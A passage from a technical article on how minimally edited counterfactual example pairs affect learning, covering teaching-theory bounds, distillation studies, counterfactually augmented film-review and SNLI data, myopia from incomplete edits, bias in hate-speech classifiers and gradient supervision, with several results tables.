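- otherwise, if the file is locked, keep it
- otherwise, apply some further rule about the file's other features

Suppose the learner queries an unmarked, unlocked file to discover the further rule. If the label is "keep", the nearest file to delete can be the same file with a deletion mark. If the label is "delete", the nearest file to keep can be the same file with a lock. Both contrasts are correct and minimal, but neither contains any information about the further rule.

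The learner then has to find the further rule from labels alone. If that rule picks out just one combination of the remaining *m* − 2 features, the learner may have to try nearly all of them. Mansouri and colleagues prove that it can need at least 2<sup>*m*−2</sup> − 1 queries, which is 7 for five features and 1,023 for twelve. This holds even when a list's label changes only twice between consecutive conditions.

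One extra feature can also remove the whole benefit. In the five-fact example, a sixth feature could reverse every label when it is present, such as a setting that makes the agent list the files to keep instead of the files to delete. When the learner asks about 000000, the nearest contrast is now 000001 instead of 101000. Every later contrast also changes only that setting, so the learner needs five queries again, the same number as with labels alone. Mansouri and colleagues call this class somewhat unnatural, but they show that any class of yes-or-no features can be extended in the same way.

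In both the decision list and the reversed labels, the problem comes from counting every changed feature as one step. If the distance measure counted a deletion mark or a reversed setting as a large change, other contrasts would be nearer, and these could reveal something about the rule. If the measure instead treated all different cases as equally far apart, any case with the opposite label would count as nearest. Contrasts would then save at most two queries compared with a learner that can ask for labels and also request one positive and one negative example.

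The best measure of distance can also change during learning. Mansouri and colleagues consider rules with *s* alternatives, such as "all of these features, or all of those", and define the distance between two cases as the share of rules the learner hasn't yet eliminated that label them differently. With this measure, the learner needs at most *s* queries, however many features there are, whereas the number of queries grows with the number of features if distance is a count of changed features. Whoever chooses the contrasts must track which rules remain, and Winston's teacher had to do much the same.

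These failures are worst cases, in which ties between equally near contrasts are broken unhelpfully. A helpful teacher might do better. Wang, Singla and Chen (2021), in *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples*, proved that if the learner asks its own questions and an ideal teacher adds a contrast of any kind after each one, the total number of examples is at most twice the teaching dimension. Without the teacher, even a learner that asks the best questions can need as many examples as the teaching dimension multiplied by a factor of up to the logarithm of the number of rules.

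Planning an ideal sequence of contrasts is generally impractical, so Wang and colleagues also studied a teacher who picks whichever permitted contrast eliminates the most rules at each step. This works very badly for some learners, sometimes worse than having no teacher, because each contrast changes what the learner asks next, which limits the teacher's later choices. This risk is bounded for a learner that always asks the question that splits the remaining rules most evenly.

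### What a gradient-trained network lacks

Modern neural networks learn through small numerical adjustments (gradient descent), and they meet few of the conditions required for the largest savings in examples.

Most importantly, standard training does not use information about how the examples were chosen. Zhu and colleagues note that the vast majority of learners treat their training data as a random sample even when a teacher has constructed it. If a network is trained on 00000 labelled "keep" and 10100 labelled "delete", it may learn the rule "delete if fact 1 is true", because that rule fits both examples. To rule it out, someone has to add 10000 with the label "keep".

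The concept class is also much larger than the 32 rules in the worked example. A large network can represent an enormous number of boundaries, and it may learn a complicated one that is right at the contrast but wrong a short distance away. A person measures an edit by the words it changes, but the network responds to numerical features that it develops during training, so two sentences that differ in one word may be far apart in those features or almost identical.

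Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, show that a network can learn a misplaced boundary when it treats nearest contrasts as ordinary data. They tried to copy a classifier, such as one that approves loans, from its answers to queries. For each rejected applicant, they also received the most similar version of that applicant that the classifier would have approved. These contrasts lie almost exactly on the original boundary. But training tends to leave a margin between the boundary and the examples, so the copied boundary moved away from the contrasts and towards the rejected applicants. Dissanayake and Dutta changed the training objective to account for how close the contrasts are to the boundary. On four real datasets, these copies agreed with the original classifier more often than copies trained in the ordinary way.

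They also calculated how quickly a learner can locate a boundary of unknown shape from nearest contrasts. One contrast is enough for a flat boundary, because the line from a query to its nearest contrast meets the boundary at a right angle. For a smoothly curved boundary around a convex region in *d* dimensions, the error after *n* contrasts shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−2/(*d*−1)</sup> when *n* is large. In three dimensions, doubling the number of contrasts halves the error. In 21 dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many contrasts, even though the learner fully uses the fact that each one is the nearest. The large savings in the table therefore depend at least as much on the rules being simple as on the contrasts.

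Networks can still gain something from examples near the boundary. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. They first prove that, in logistic regression, an example contributes information about the boundary in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the teacher assigns to it. This factor is 0.25 on the boundary, where *p* = 0.5, and about 0.01 where *p* = 0.99, so an example on the boundary counts about 25 times as much as a very clear one, other things being equal. The proof assumes that the teacher's probabilities are correct and that the contrasts are otherwise spread out much like the ordinary examples.

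Hamman and colleagues tested language models on six datasets with budgets of 8 to 512 training examples. One student model learned only from ordinary examples, while another learned from half as many, each paired with a minimally edited version that changed the teacher model's answer, so both had the same total. The pairs generally gave better results, especially with 64 examples or fewer. With eight examples from a set of film reviews, the pairs raised one distillation method's score by more than 10 points.

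This is a fairer comparison than adding contrasts to the existing data, but the student also received the teacher's probabilities. A probability close to 0.5 shows that an example lies near the boundary, which is part of what Mansouri's learner gets from knowing how the contrasts were chosen. A human annotator who writes only "keep" or "delete" doesn't provide that information. The experiment also needed a finished teacher model to check that each edit changed the answer, and a developer teaching a new boundary may not have one.

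An example near the boundary can also do harm when it isn't paired with its counterfactual. *COFFEQA* (2026) extends the method to answering questions about a supplied text. It reports that distillation with very few training examples can get significantly worse when the teacher only narrowly prefers its answers to the alternatives on those examples. Pairing these examples with their counterfactuals helped the student approximate the teacher's boundary around them.

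## Does training on minimally edited pairs improve a text classifier?

Earlier research on counterfactual pairs relied on people instead of a finished model to write the edits. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rewrite film reviews. Workers had to reverse each review's opinion, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes.

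One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another changed the description of a film's setting from "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic."

Two workers edited each review, and they mostly changed different words. Of the word positions that at least one of them changed, both changed only 25.5% on average, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews. Many different edits can therefore change a review's label, and the edited version may not be the closest example with a different label.

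### Film reviews

The researchers kept one edit per review, which gave 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing. They trained several classifiers, including a small recurrent network, which processes text word by word, and BERT, a larger model already trained on a lot of ordinary text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training reviews | Network, original reviews | Network, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
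|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The network trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on the edited ones. Training on both kinds raised its score on edited reviews to 92.0%, and it scored 81.5% on original ones (81.7% in the paper's text). Training on twice as many original reviews instead raised the score on edited reviews by only 3.9 points.

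The problem shows up in simpler word-counting classifiers, which treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one when trained only on the original reviews. Both are spurious features. Suppose "horror" appears in 100 reviews, 80 of them negative. The editors reverse the sentiment of all 100 but leave the word in place because it describes genre, not opinion, so 80 of the edited reviews are positive. In the combined data, "horror" appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts sentiment. The edited reviews alone would teach the opposite association, which is probably why classifiers trained only on them did badly on the originals.

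The ratio of edited to original reviews also matters. When trained on the 1,700 edited reviews plus 19,000 originals, the network scored 79.5% on edited reviews, well below the 92.0% it reached with far fewer originals. Most of the 19,000 had no edited counterpart, so genre words presumably became useful for classification again.

BERT relied on such words much less, so it had less to gain. With 3,400 training reviews in total, it scored 1.7 points lower on original reviews when half the training data was edited, a small drop of about eight reviews out of 488.

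Edited reviews have a distinct style, and BERT distinguished them from originals 77.3% of the time. Some of the gain on edited test reviews may therefore come from learning the editors' style, so tests on other material are more informative. With training sets of equal size, including edited examples raised BERT's score by 5.1 points on Amazon product reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. It raised the recurrent network's score by 16.8 points on Amazon.

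But those test sets contained unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with balanced sets in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, and BERT gained 3.3, 10.2 and 2.3 points. A slightly different recurrent network gained only 2.5 points on Amazon, so the earlier recurrent network's figure was probably unreliable.

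### Sentence pairs

The 2019 experiment also used SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "sleeping" and "cat" help reveal the answer. Each pair consists of a premise, which describes a scene, followed by a hypothesis. The classifier must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Students are inside of a lecture hall" implies "Students are indoors". One worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise.

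Workers made four edited versions of each seed example. They changed the hypothesis to produce each of the other two labels, then restored the original hypothesis and changed the premise to produce the same two labels. Three other workers checked each result. This process expanded about 1,670 seeds into 8,300 training pairs.

Of the five versions of a pair, three have the same hypothesis but different labels, so a classifier that ignores the premise can get only one of the three right. In ordinary pairs, the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. A recurrent network trained on only the hypotheses of 500,000 ordinary pairs labelled 69.0% of the original test pairs correctly, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. It scored 15.4% on pairs with an edited premise, because the hypothesis still pointed to the old label. When trained on only the hypotheses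 of the 8,300 seeds and edited pairs, the network scored only 44.0% on the original test pairs, because those hypotheses revealed much less about the labels.

The main results for sentence pairs come from BERT, which saw both sentences:

| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Edited premise | Edited hypothesis | All edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 seeds | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 49.6 |
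| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| 8,300 seeds and edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| 500,000 ordinary | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

A classifier trained on 8,300 examples that included edits scored higher on edited pairs than one trained on 500,000 examples without edits, a gain in sample efficiency of at least sixtyfold on this test. The whole advantage came from pairs with edited premises. On pairs with edited hypotheses, the classifier trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs scored 4.7 points higher.

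The same kind of worker, following the same instructions, produced both the training edits and the test edits, so only a model trained on edits had practised on examples like those in the test. On original pairs the ranking reversed. The model trained on 8,300 examples with edits scored 4.3 points below the one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples and 16.9 points below the one trained on 500,000. Training on edits made the boundary more accurate around the seed examples but reduced accuracy somewhat elsewhere.

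### Why removing a shortcut should help

In their 2020 paper, Kaushik and colleagues used a small statistical model to explain why a learner picks up a spurious feature at all. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> be the opinion words in a review, *x*<sub>2</sub> the genre words and *y* the label. Some background fact *z*, such as the film's budget, affects both kinds of words, but only the opinion words determine the label. With all constants set to 1 for simplicity, the model is

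*x*<sub>1</sub> = *z* + *u*<sub>1</sub>,  *x*<sub>2</sub> = *z* + *u*<sub>2</sub>,  *y* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>3</sub>

where *z* and each *u* are independent random quantities with variance 1. A learner that fits a straight line by least squares gives *x*<sub>1</sub> a weight of 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> a weight of 0, so it ignores genre, as it should.

Now suppose the learner sees *x*<sub>1</sub> only through noise with variance *s*. The weights become

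weight on *x*<sub>1</sub> = 3/(3 + 2*s*),  weight on *x*<sub>2</sub> = *s*/(3 + 2*s*)

With *s* = 1, the weight on opinion is 0.6 and the weight on genre is 0.2. As the noise grows without limit, the weight on opinion falls to 0 and the weight on genre rises to 0.5. The learner relies more on genre because it carries indirect evidence about the opinion, which the learner can't see clearly. The paper argues that a network trained on a few thousand reviews is affected in a similar way by having only a rough grasp of sarcasm and faint praise.

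An editor changes *x*<sub>1</sub> and leaves *x*<sub>2</sub> alone, which breaks the link between genre and label. The learner should then give genre no weight, however poorly it detects opinions. The conclusion is the same if the reviewer's opinion causes the words rather than the reverse. Kaushik and colleagues call the analysis speculative, and real text doesn't divide neatly into two variables.

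The model does make a prediction that one can check. Replacing the edited words in the training reviews with random words should push a classifier towards spurious features and hurt it most on unfamiliar data. Scrambling the words that editors left alone should do less harm there, or even help. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers scrambled all the words of one kind in the 1,700 original training reviews:

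| Classifier and scrambled words | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, edited words | about −11 | −28.7 |
| Support vector machine, other words | about −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT, other words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The support vector machine's results matched the prediction. Its improvement on Yelp is striking because editors change only a small part of each review, so scrambling the unedited words destroys far more text than scrambling the edited ones. BERT got worse in both cases, but its drop on Yelp was much smaller when the edited words were left intact. The pattern didn't appear when an automatic method, rather than a person, picked out the "important" words.

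A similar test on sentence pairs gives weaker support. It used words that people had highlighted as important, rather than words they had edited. BERT's performance again dropped more when the researchers scrambled the highlighted words than when they scrambled the others. But the test included only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and many of these had few other words to scramble, so some of the difference must come from the number of words scrambled.

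The quality of the edits also mattered. The researchers tried four automatic methods of the time for reversing a review's sentiment. On balanced Amazon reviews, BERT scored 83.3% when trained with human edits, 80.0% with ordinary reviews alone, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with automatic edits.

### A test on a different corpus

The sentence-pair results did not show whether edits would help on unedited text. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared the same 8,300 seeds and edited pairs with five random samples of 8,300 ordinary pairs. They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and tested it on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with premises from ten other sources.

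Training on the edited data worked better than training on the 1,700 seeds alone, but an equal number of new ordinary pairs helped at least as much as the edits. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal had found much the same with yes/no reading questions. If an edit takes as long to write as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a lack of variety explains part of this. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary samples. Five versions of one scene repeat most of their words, so a model learns less from them about the rest of the language.

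Edits also did some harm. One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. The model trained on edits did worse on this test than the model trained on ordinary pairs, and even worse than the one trained on the seeds alone. Workers often use "no" or "not" to write a contradiction, so the edits may have strengthened an association between negation and contradiction that was already in the seeds (the next section covers such cases).

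The two sets of results are compatible. The 2019 test covered small changes to familiar scenes, where the edited data worked best, while MNLI covered new scenes, where variety in the training data matters more. BERT's lower score on original SNLI pairs was an early sign of the second result.

This doesn't explain why edited film reviews helped on Amazon and Yelp. A likely reason is that relying on a spurious feature hurts accuracy only where the feature stops predicting the label. Genre words are little help in classifying a review of a kitchen appliance, so a classifier that has stopped using them loses nothing. MNLI's creators, however, collected hypotheses in much the same way as SNLI's, so the giveaway words probably still predict the label there, and a model that has learned from the edits to ignore them loses some accuracy. If so, MNLI is still a fair test of whether edits improve accuracy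 on new text, but a poor test of whether the model has learned the true boundary.

Later work suggests but does not establish that more varied questions help more. In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) had language models write new questions and answers based on a reading-comprehension dataset, then added tens of thousands of them to its training data. A method that kept its questions close to the originals raised RoBERTa's accuracy on six other datasets by an average of 2.9 points, while the best of the freer methods raised it by 4.2. But questions from another model, which differed from the originals about as much as any, raised it by only 3.0. The closest questions also contained more errors, about 20% against under 5% for two of the freer models, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment also had no control that added the same number of ordinary questions.

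### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments confirm that training on edits helps most on edited test items. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies opinions about one aspect of a product or service. Adding the paper's own validated edits raised ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% and the score on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. Edits from two cruder sources slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports general improvements on human-edited items in a multilingual classification task.

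Training on minimally edited pairs may add little to plain fine-tuning on ordinary test items. In *Macro* (2026), plain fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement over an untrained model on two multilingual tasks. Only one of the tested sources of edits helped on both tasks, and another lowered accuracy by 0.8% on one task and 2.2% on the other.

Many of these comparisons add edited examples to the original data without adding the same number of ordinary examples to the baseline. *iFlip* (2026), for instance, trains the model with edits on twice as many examples as the model without them. Such a test can show that edits are worth using when they are already available, but not whether they help more than additional ordinary examples would.

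The distillation study by Hamman and colleagues does hold the total constant. These are its results for one small student model on ordinary test sets, in percent:

| Task | 8 ordinary examples | 4 pairs | 512 ordinary examples | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 67.1 | 75.8 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| Snippets of film reviews | 61.7 | 71.9 | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| Tweets | 58.0 | 62.9 | 80.2 | 78.4 |
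| Is the sentence grammatical? | 69.3 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 79.1 |

With eight training examples, minimally edited pairs give higher scores than unpaired examples on all four tasks, although scores from so few examples vary by several points between runs. With 512 examples, the pairs give lower scores on two of the tasks. Lack of variety is again a plausible explanation, since 256 pairs contain only 256 independent starting points. Grammar is the clearest exception, perhaps because the two classes often differ by only one wrong word.

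When the researchers removed the teacher model's probabilities and left only the labels, the pairs still helped, but much less.

*COFFEQA* extends the equal-budget comparison to answering questions about a passage. Across five datasets and budgets of 16 to 256 examples, training on pairs raised the average score of one small student model from 66.4 to 69.3 and of another from 66.2 to 67.7. On three datasets from other sources, the gains were about one point, though with only 16 examples the second model did slightly worse with pairs on all three.

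However, this comparison makes the pairs look more useful than they are, because both methods started from the examples the teacher was least certain about. In a separate test with 100 ordinary examples, the least certain ones gave an average score of 66.0, while more clear-cut ones gave 72 to 73. That difference is more than twice the benefit of the pairs, so a developer might gain more by choosing clear-cut examples than by adding pairs.

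The largest student in either distillation study had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. BERT gained less from edited film reviews than the small recurrent network did, because it already relied less on genre words. A much larger model may rely on fewer such cues, so these experiments may overstate how much the same pairs would improve it.

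## Why can contrast pairs put the boundary in the wrong place?

Huang and colleagues found that training on edited sentence pairs can make a classifier worse on new text, which they blamed partly on a lack of variety in the edits. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how this lack of variety can move the boundary. A model learns from an edit that the changed feature matters, but it can also learn to ignore the features that the editor left unchanged.

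In their example, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It implies the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which contradicts the premise. Changing "two" to "three" would also have contradicted it. But if every editor changes the verb, the number matches the premise in both versions of every pair, so it no longer helps to predict the label. A model trained on these pairs can learn to check only the verb and may then accept a hypothesis about three children.

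The same process stopped film-review classifiers from relying on "horror". It removes the influence of any feature that stays the same while the label changes, whether or not the feature is spurious.

### A linear model of the problem

Joshi and He work through the problem with a linear model. The label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Robust features, such as whether the verbs and numbers match, have the same relationship with the label everywhere, while spurious features may not. Each kind varies around a mean that depends on the label:

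*x*<sub>r</sub> ~ N(*y*μ<sub>r</sub>, I),  *x*<sub>s</sub> ~ N(*y*μ<sub>s</sub>, I)

The length of each μ measures how strongly those features are associated with the label, and both lengths are 1. The learner has unlimited data and fits a linear rule by least squares.

Without edits, the learner can't distinguish robust features from spurious ones, so it uses both. A complete edit reverses the label, changes every robust feature to its typical value for the new label, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. The spurious features then appear equally often with each label, so the learner does not use them.

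Now suppose the editors change only some of the robust features, with mean μ<sub>1</sub>, and never touch the others, with mean μ<sub>2</sub>. Let *a* = ‖μ<sub>1</sub>‖² be the share of the robust signal that the edits cover. The learner's weights are:

| Training data | Weight on μ<sub>1</sub> features | Weight on μ<sub>2</sub> features | Weight on spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | μ<sub>1</sub>/3 | μ<sub>2</sub>/3 | μ<sub>s</sub>/3 |
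| Edits to all robust features | μ<sub>1</sub>/2 | μ<sub>2</sub>/2 | 0 |
| Edits to μ<sub>1</sub> features only | μ<sub>1</sub>/(1 + *a*) | 0 | 0 |

Incomplete edits remove the shortcut, but they also remove real evidence. To compare the two effects, Joshi and He measure the average squared difference between a learner's output and the ideal rule's, on test data where the spurious features no longer correlate with the label. Without edits, this error is 1/6. They conclude that incomplete edits are worse than none if *a* is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

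However, their proof leaves out a term. The edited and unedited robust features both go with the label, so they are correlated with each other in the test data, and the edited ones can partly stand in for the missing ones. When the calculation includes this correlation, the error with incomplete edits is

(1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*))

This exceeds 1/6 only when *a* is below 1/2. If verbs carry 30% of the robust signal, editing only verbs gives an error of 0.27, compared with 0.17 for no edits. If verbs carry 70%, the error falls to 0.09.

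The threshold also depends on the strength of the shortcut. If ‖μ<sub>s</sub>‖² is *s* instead of 1, the same calculation shows that incomplete edits do harm when *a* < 1/(1 + *s*). With *s* = 4, edits need to cover only a fifth of the robust signal to avoid doing harm, but with *s* = 0.25 they need to cover four fifths. Incomplete edits are therefore more likely to harm a model that barely relies on the shortcut than one that relies on it heavily.

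Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the problem myopia. They analyse a different linear classifier and measure how closely its direction matches the ideal one. With equal variances, their formulas imply the same threshold, 1/(1 + *s*). They suggest that edits work better for film reviews than for sentence pairs because sentiment depends on relatively few features, so editors cover most of them. A hypothesis can contradict its premise in many more ways.

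### Training on one type of edit

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the human edits to SNLI sentence pairs into six types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 seed examples and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Type of test edit | Ordinary pairs | Trained on word replacements | Trained on insertions | Trained on phrase replacements |
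|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replaced | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Words inserted | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Phrase replaced | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| Number changed | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Negation changed | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
| Words deleted | 65.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it by 7.4 on word replacements. It also helped with deletions, perhaps because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. The largest drop was on negation, although that test had only 80 items. Training on phrase replacements caused smaller drops in other categories, probably because phrase replacements include many kinds of change.

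The result for insertions is more reliable than the one for word replacements. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with different samples of SNLI, training on insertions still reduced accuracy on word replacements, from 75.1% to 71.1%. But the model trained on word replacements now beat the ordinary model on all six types, so its losses in the table may be an accident of the original sample.

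The harm was also smaller when edits made up less of the data. In one test, only 10% of the 7,000 training sentence pairs were edits. The model trained with insertions scored 80.4% on word replacements, slightly above the ordinary model's 79.9%, but its advantage on insertions shrank to 0.9 points. The many ordinary examples kept the unedited features useful, and presumably the shortcuts too.

Yes/no reading questions gave mixed results. The training set had 9,427 questions, including 683 edits. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested, including number changes, where it rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it by two to three points on word and phrase replacements.

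### More types of edit and more data

Developers would normally train on several types of edit at once. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 sentence pairs and added one type at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy on MNLI, the dataset with premises from other sources, rose as the number of types increased. With all the types included, accuracy was higher than with ordinary pairs. The amount of data never changed, so the improvement came from the greater variety of edits.

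Collecting more edits of the same kind didn't have this effect. Below about 2,000 examples, edited data gave higher accuracy on MNLI than the same amount of ordinary data. Above that, accuracy with edited data levelled off, while accuracy with ordinary data kept rising and overtook it. A likely reason is that new ordinary examples keep adding new robust features, whereas editors tend to repeat the same changes. For the yes/no questions, the two kinds of data were about equal at 1,000 examples, and performance on a different reading dataset then fell as the number of edits grew.

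The effect also depended on the model. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference too small to mean much. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn from the few ordinary examples in which a rarer feature decides the label.

The crossing point at 2,000 examples is not a general rule. Fan and colleagues used the same human edits and also tested on MNLI, but in their runs, edited data usually beat the same amount of original data. The exception was a small recurrent network on sentence pairs.

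A classifier trained on edited film reviews did show signs of myopia, though, and tended to fail on sentences with complex structure. One review begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops" and goes on to praise the film. A model trained on original reviews rated it 99% likely to be positive, while the model trained on edits classified it as negative. Editors mostly change individual words, so a model may learn to react to "predictable" and give too little weight to "but".

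### Shortcuts that the edits create

An edit can also introduce a new spurious feature or strengthen an old one. Huang and colleagues suspected that edits had done this with negation, and Joshi and He confirmed it. In the SNLI seeds, most hypotheses containing a negation word already contradicted their premises, and the edits increased that share. Joshi and He then tested models on MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edits. The edits also strengthened the link between a hypothesis repeating most of the premise's words and being implied by it.

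In content moderation, such mistakes can silence the people a system is meant to protect. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) examines classifiers for sexism and hate speech. Suppose an editor changes "women can't drive" to "beginners can't drive" to make it non-sexist. The two sentences differ only in their first word, so a classifier may learn to treat "women" as a sign of sexism. It could then flag a woman's account of being harassed.

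Sen and colleagues trained some classifiers on original posts and others on a mixture that included edited ones. For hate speech, about half the mixture was edited. For sexism, a quarter was, because the available edits only turned sexist posts into non-sexist ones. They tested the classifiers on tweets from other datasets that mention gender or identity groups, and on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases. None of the test posts were edits. These are the error rates for BERT, in percent:

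| Test | Harmless posts flagged, original data | Harmless posts flagged, with edits | Harmful posts missed, original data | Harmful posts missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16 | 37 | 64 | 33 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32 | 49 | 57 | 41 |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36 | 43 | 44 | 24 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24 | 8 | 35 | 13 |

In the first three rows, BERT flagged more harmless posts after training on edits, but it also missed fewer harmful ones. Some of this may be because BERT became more likely to flag any post that mentions a group, which a developer could offset by requiring a higher score before flagging. In the sexism training sets, sexist posts made up 44% of the original data and 50% of the mixture, which could also make the classifier flag more posts.

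Comparing types of edit gives clearer evidence about the cause. Sen and colleagues trained additional models on data that was 20% edits. Some were trained only on edits to identity or gender words, some on more general edits such as added negations, and some on both. On sexism posts from the training source that contained gendered words, a simple word-counting classifier trained on edits to gendered words flagged 35% of the harmless posts, compared with 23% for one trained on general edits. Both missed 28% of the sexist posts, so a lower threshold for flagging can't explain the gap.

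With BERT, the same comparison gave a small difference, 29% against 27%. On HateCheck, however, edits to identity words produced high false-positive rates for both sexism and hate speech.

The last row of the table also fits this explanation. About 55% of the hate-speech edits changed words that express feelings, so these pairs often kept the group's name and changed the attitude towards it. BERT became better at recognising posts such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless. A moderation dataset therefore needs pairs that name the same group in both a hateful and a harmless post.

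### Varied and larger edits

The most direct remedy is to vary what the editors change. On HateCheck, a test of hate speech detection, mixing edits to identity words with general edits reduced false positives without lowering the overall score. Joshi and He propose having a language model suggest edits to different parts of a sentence and having people label the results.

Another option is to allow edits larger than the minimum. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) took the main concepts from a sentence in a film review, such as "movie" and "plot devices". They had a language model tuned to the opposite sentiment write a new sentence using those concepts. The new sentence keeps the topic but can change the structure and much of the wording.

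The table below gives accuracy in percent for RoBERTa models trained on 8,173 sentences each. In every row except the first, 2,203 of those sentences are edits. The larger edits are from the version that kept the original sentence's neutral opening.

| Source of edits | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp | Film-review contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 90.4 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| Minimal edits, automatic method A | 90.0 | 77.0 | 93.2 | 86.7 |
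| Minimal edits, automatic method B | 91.0 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 89.4 |
| Larger edits, automatic | 91.9 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 90.0 |
| Minimal edits, human | 91.9 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 92.8 |

The larger edits beat both automatic methods on all four tests, but the gains over using no edits were at most 1.5 points outside film reviews. Human minimal edits were better on tweets and contrast sets.

The size of the edits may not be the main reason they improved on the other automatic methods. The larger edits were also more fluent and more likely to have the right label, although only about half of a sample of 50 reversed the sentiment. When Howard and colleagues compared closer and looser edits from their own generator, the closer ones did slightly better on Amazon (92.0% against 91.5%) and on tweets, and about the same on Yelp. Dropping the requirement to keep the original concepts made results worse on every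 test except ordinary film reviews. They conclude that the best edits lie between a minimal change and an unrelated new sentence.

Even varied edits can't make up for a lack of seed examples. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) compares edited medical images with freely generated ones. When few labelled images were available, the edited versions were too similar to one another, and the freely generated images gave better results.

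### Training on the direction of the edit

Ordinary training shuffles the examples, so the model never learns which ones form a pair. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, use this discarded information. Suppose *x*<sub>i</sub> and *x*<sub>j</sub> are the numerical representations of an example and its edited version. The difference *x*<sub>j</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of the edit. The model's gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> at *x*<sub>i</sub> is the direction in which its output changes fastest. Gradient supervision adds a penalty when the two directions disagree:

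L<sub>GS</sub> = 1 − cos(*g*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>)

The penalty is 0 when the directions match and 1 when they are at right angles. Two examples with different labels only require the boundary to pass somewhere between them, at any angle. The penalty encourages the model to place the boundary at right angles to the edit.

Teney and colleagues tested this with small networks that average the words in a text and ignore their order. As a control, they also applied the penalty to random pairs. The first four results are for models trained on film reviews, and the last is for models trained on SNLI sentence pairs and tested on MNLI. All are accuracies in percent.

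| Training | Edited film reviews | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 55.3 | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
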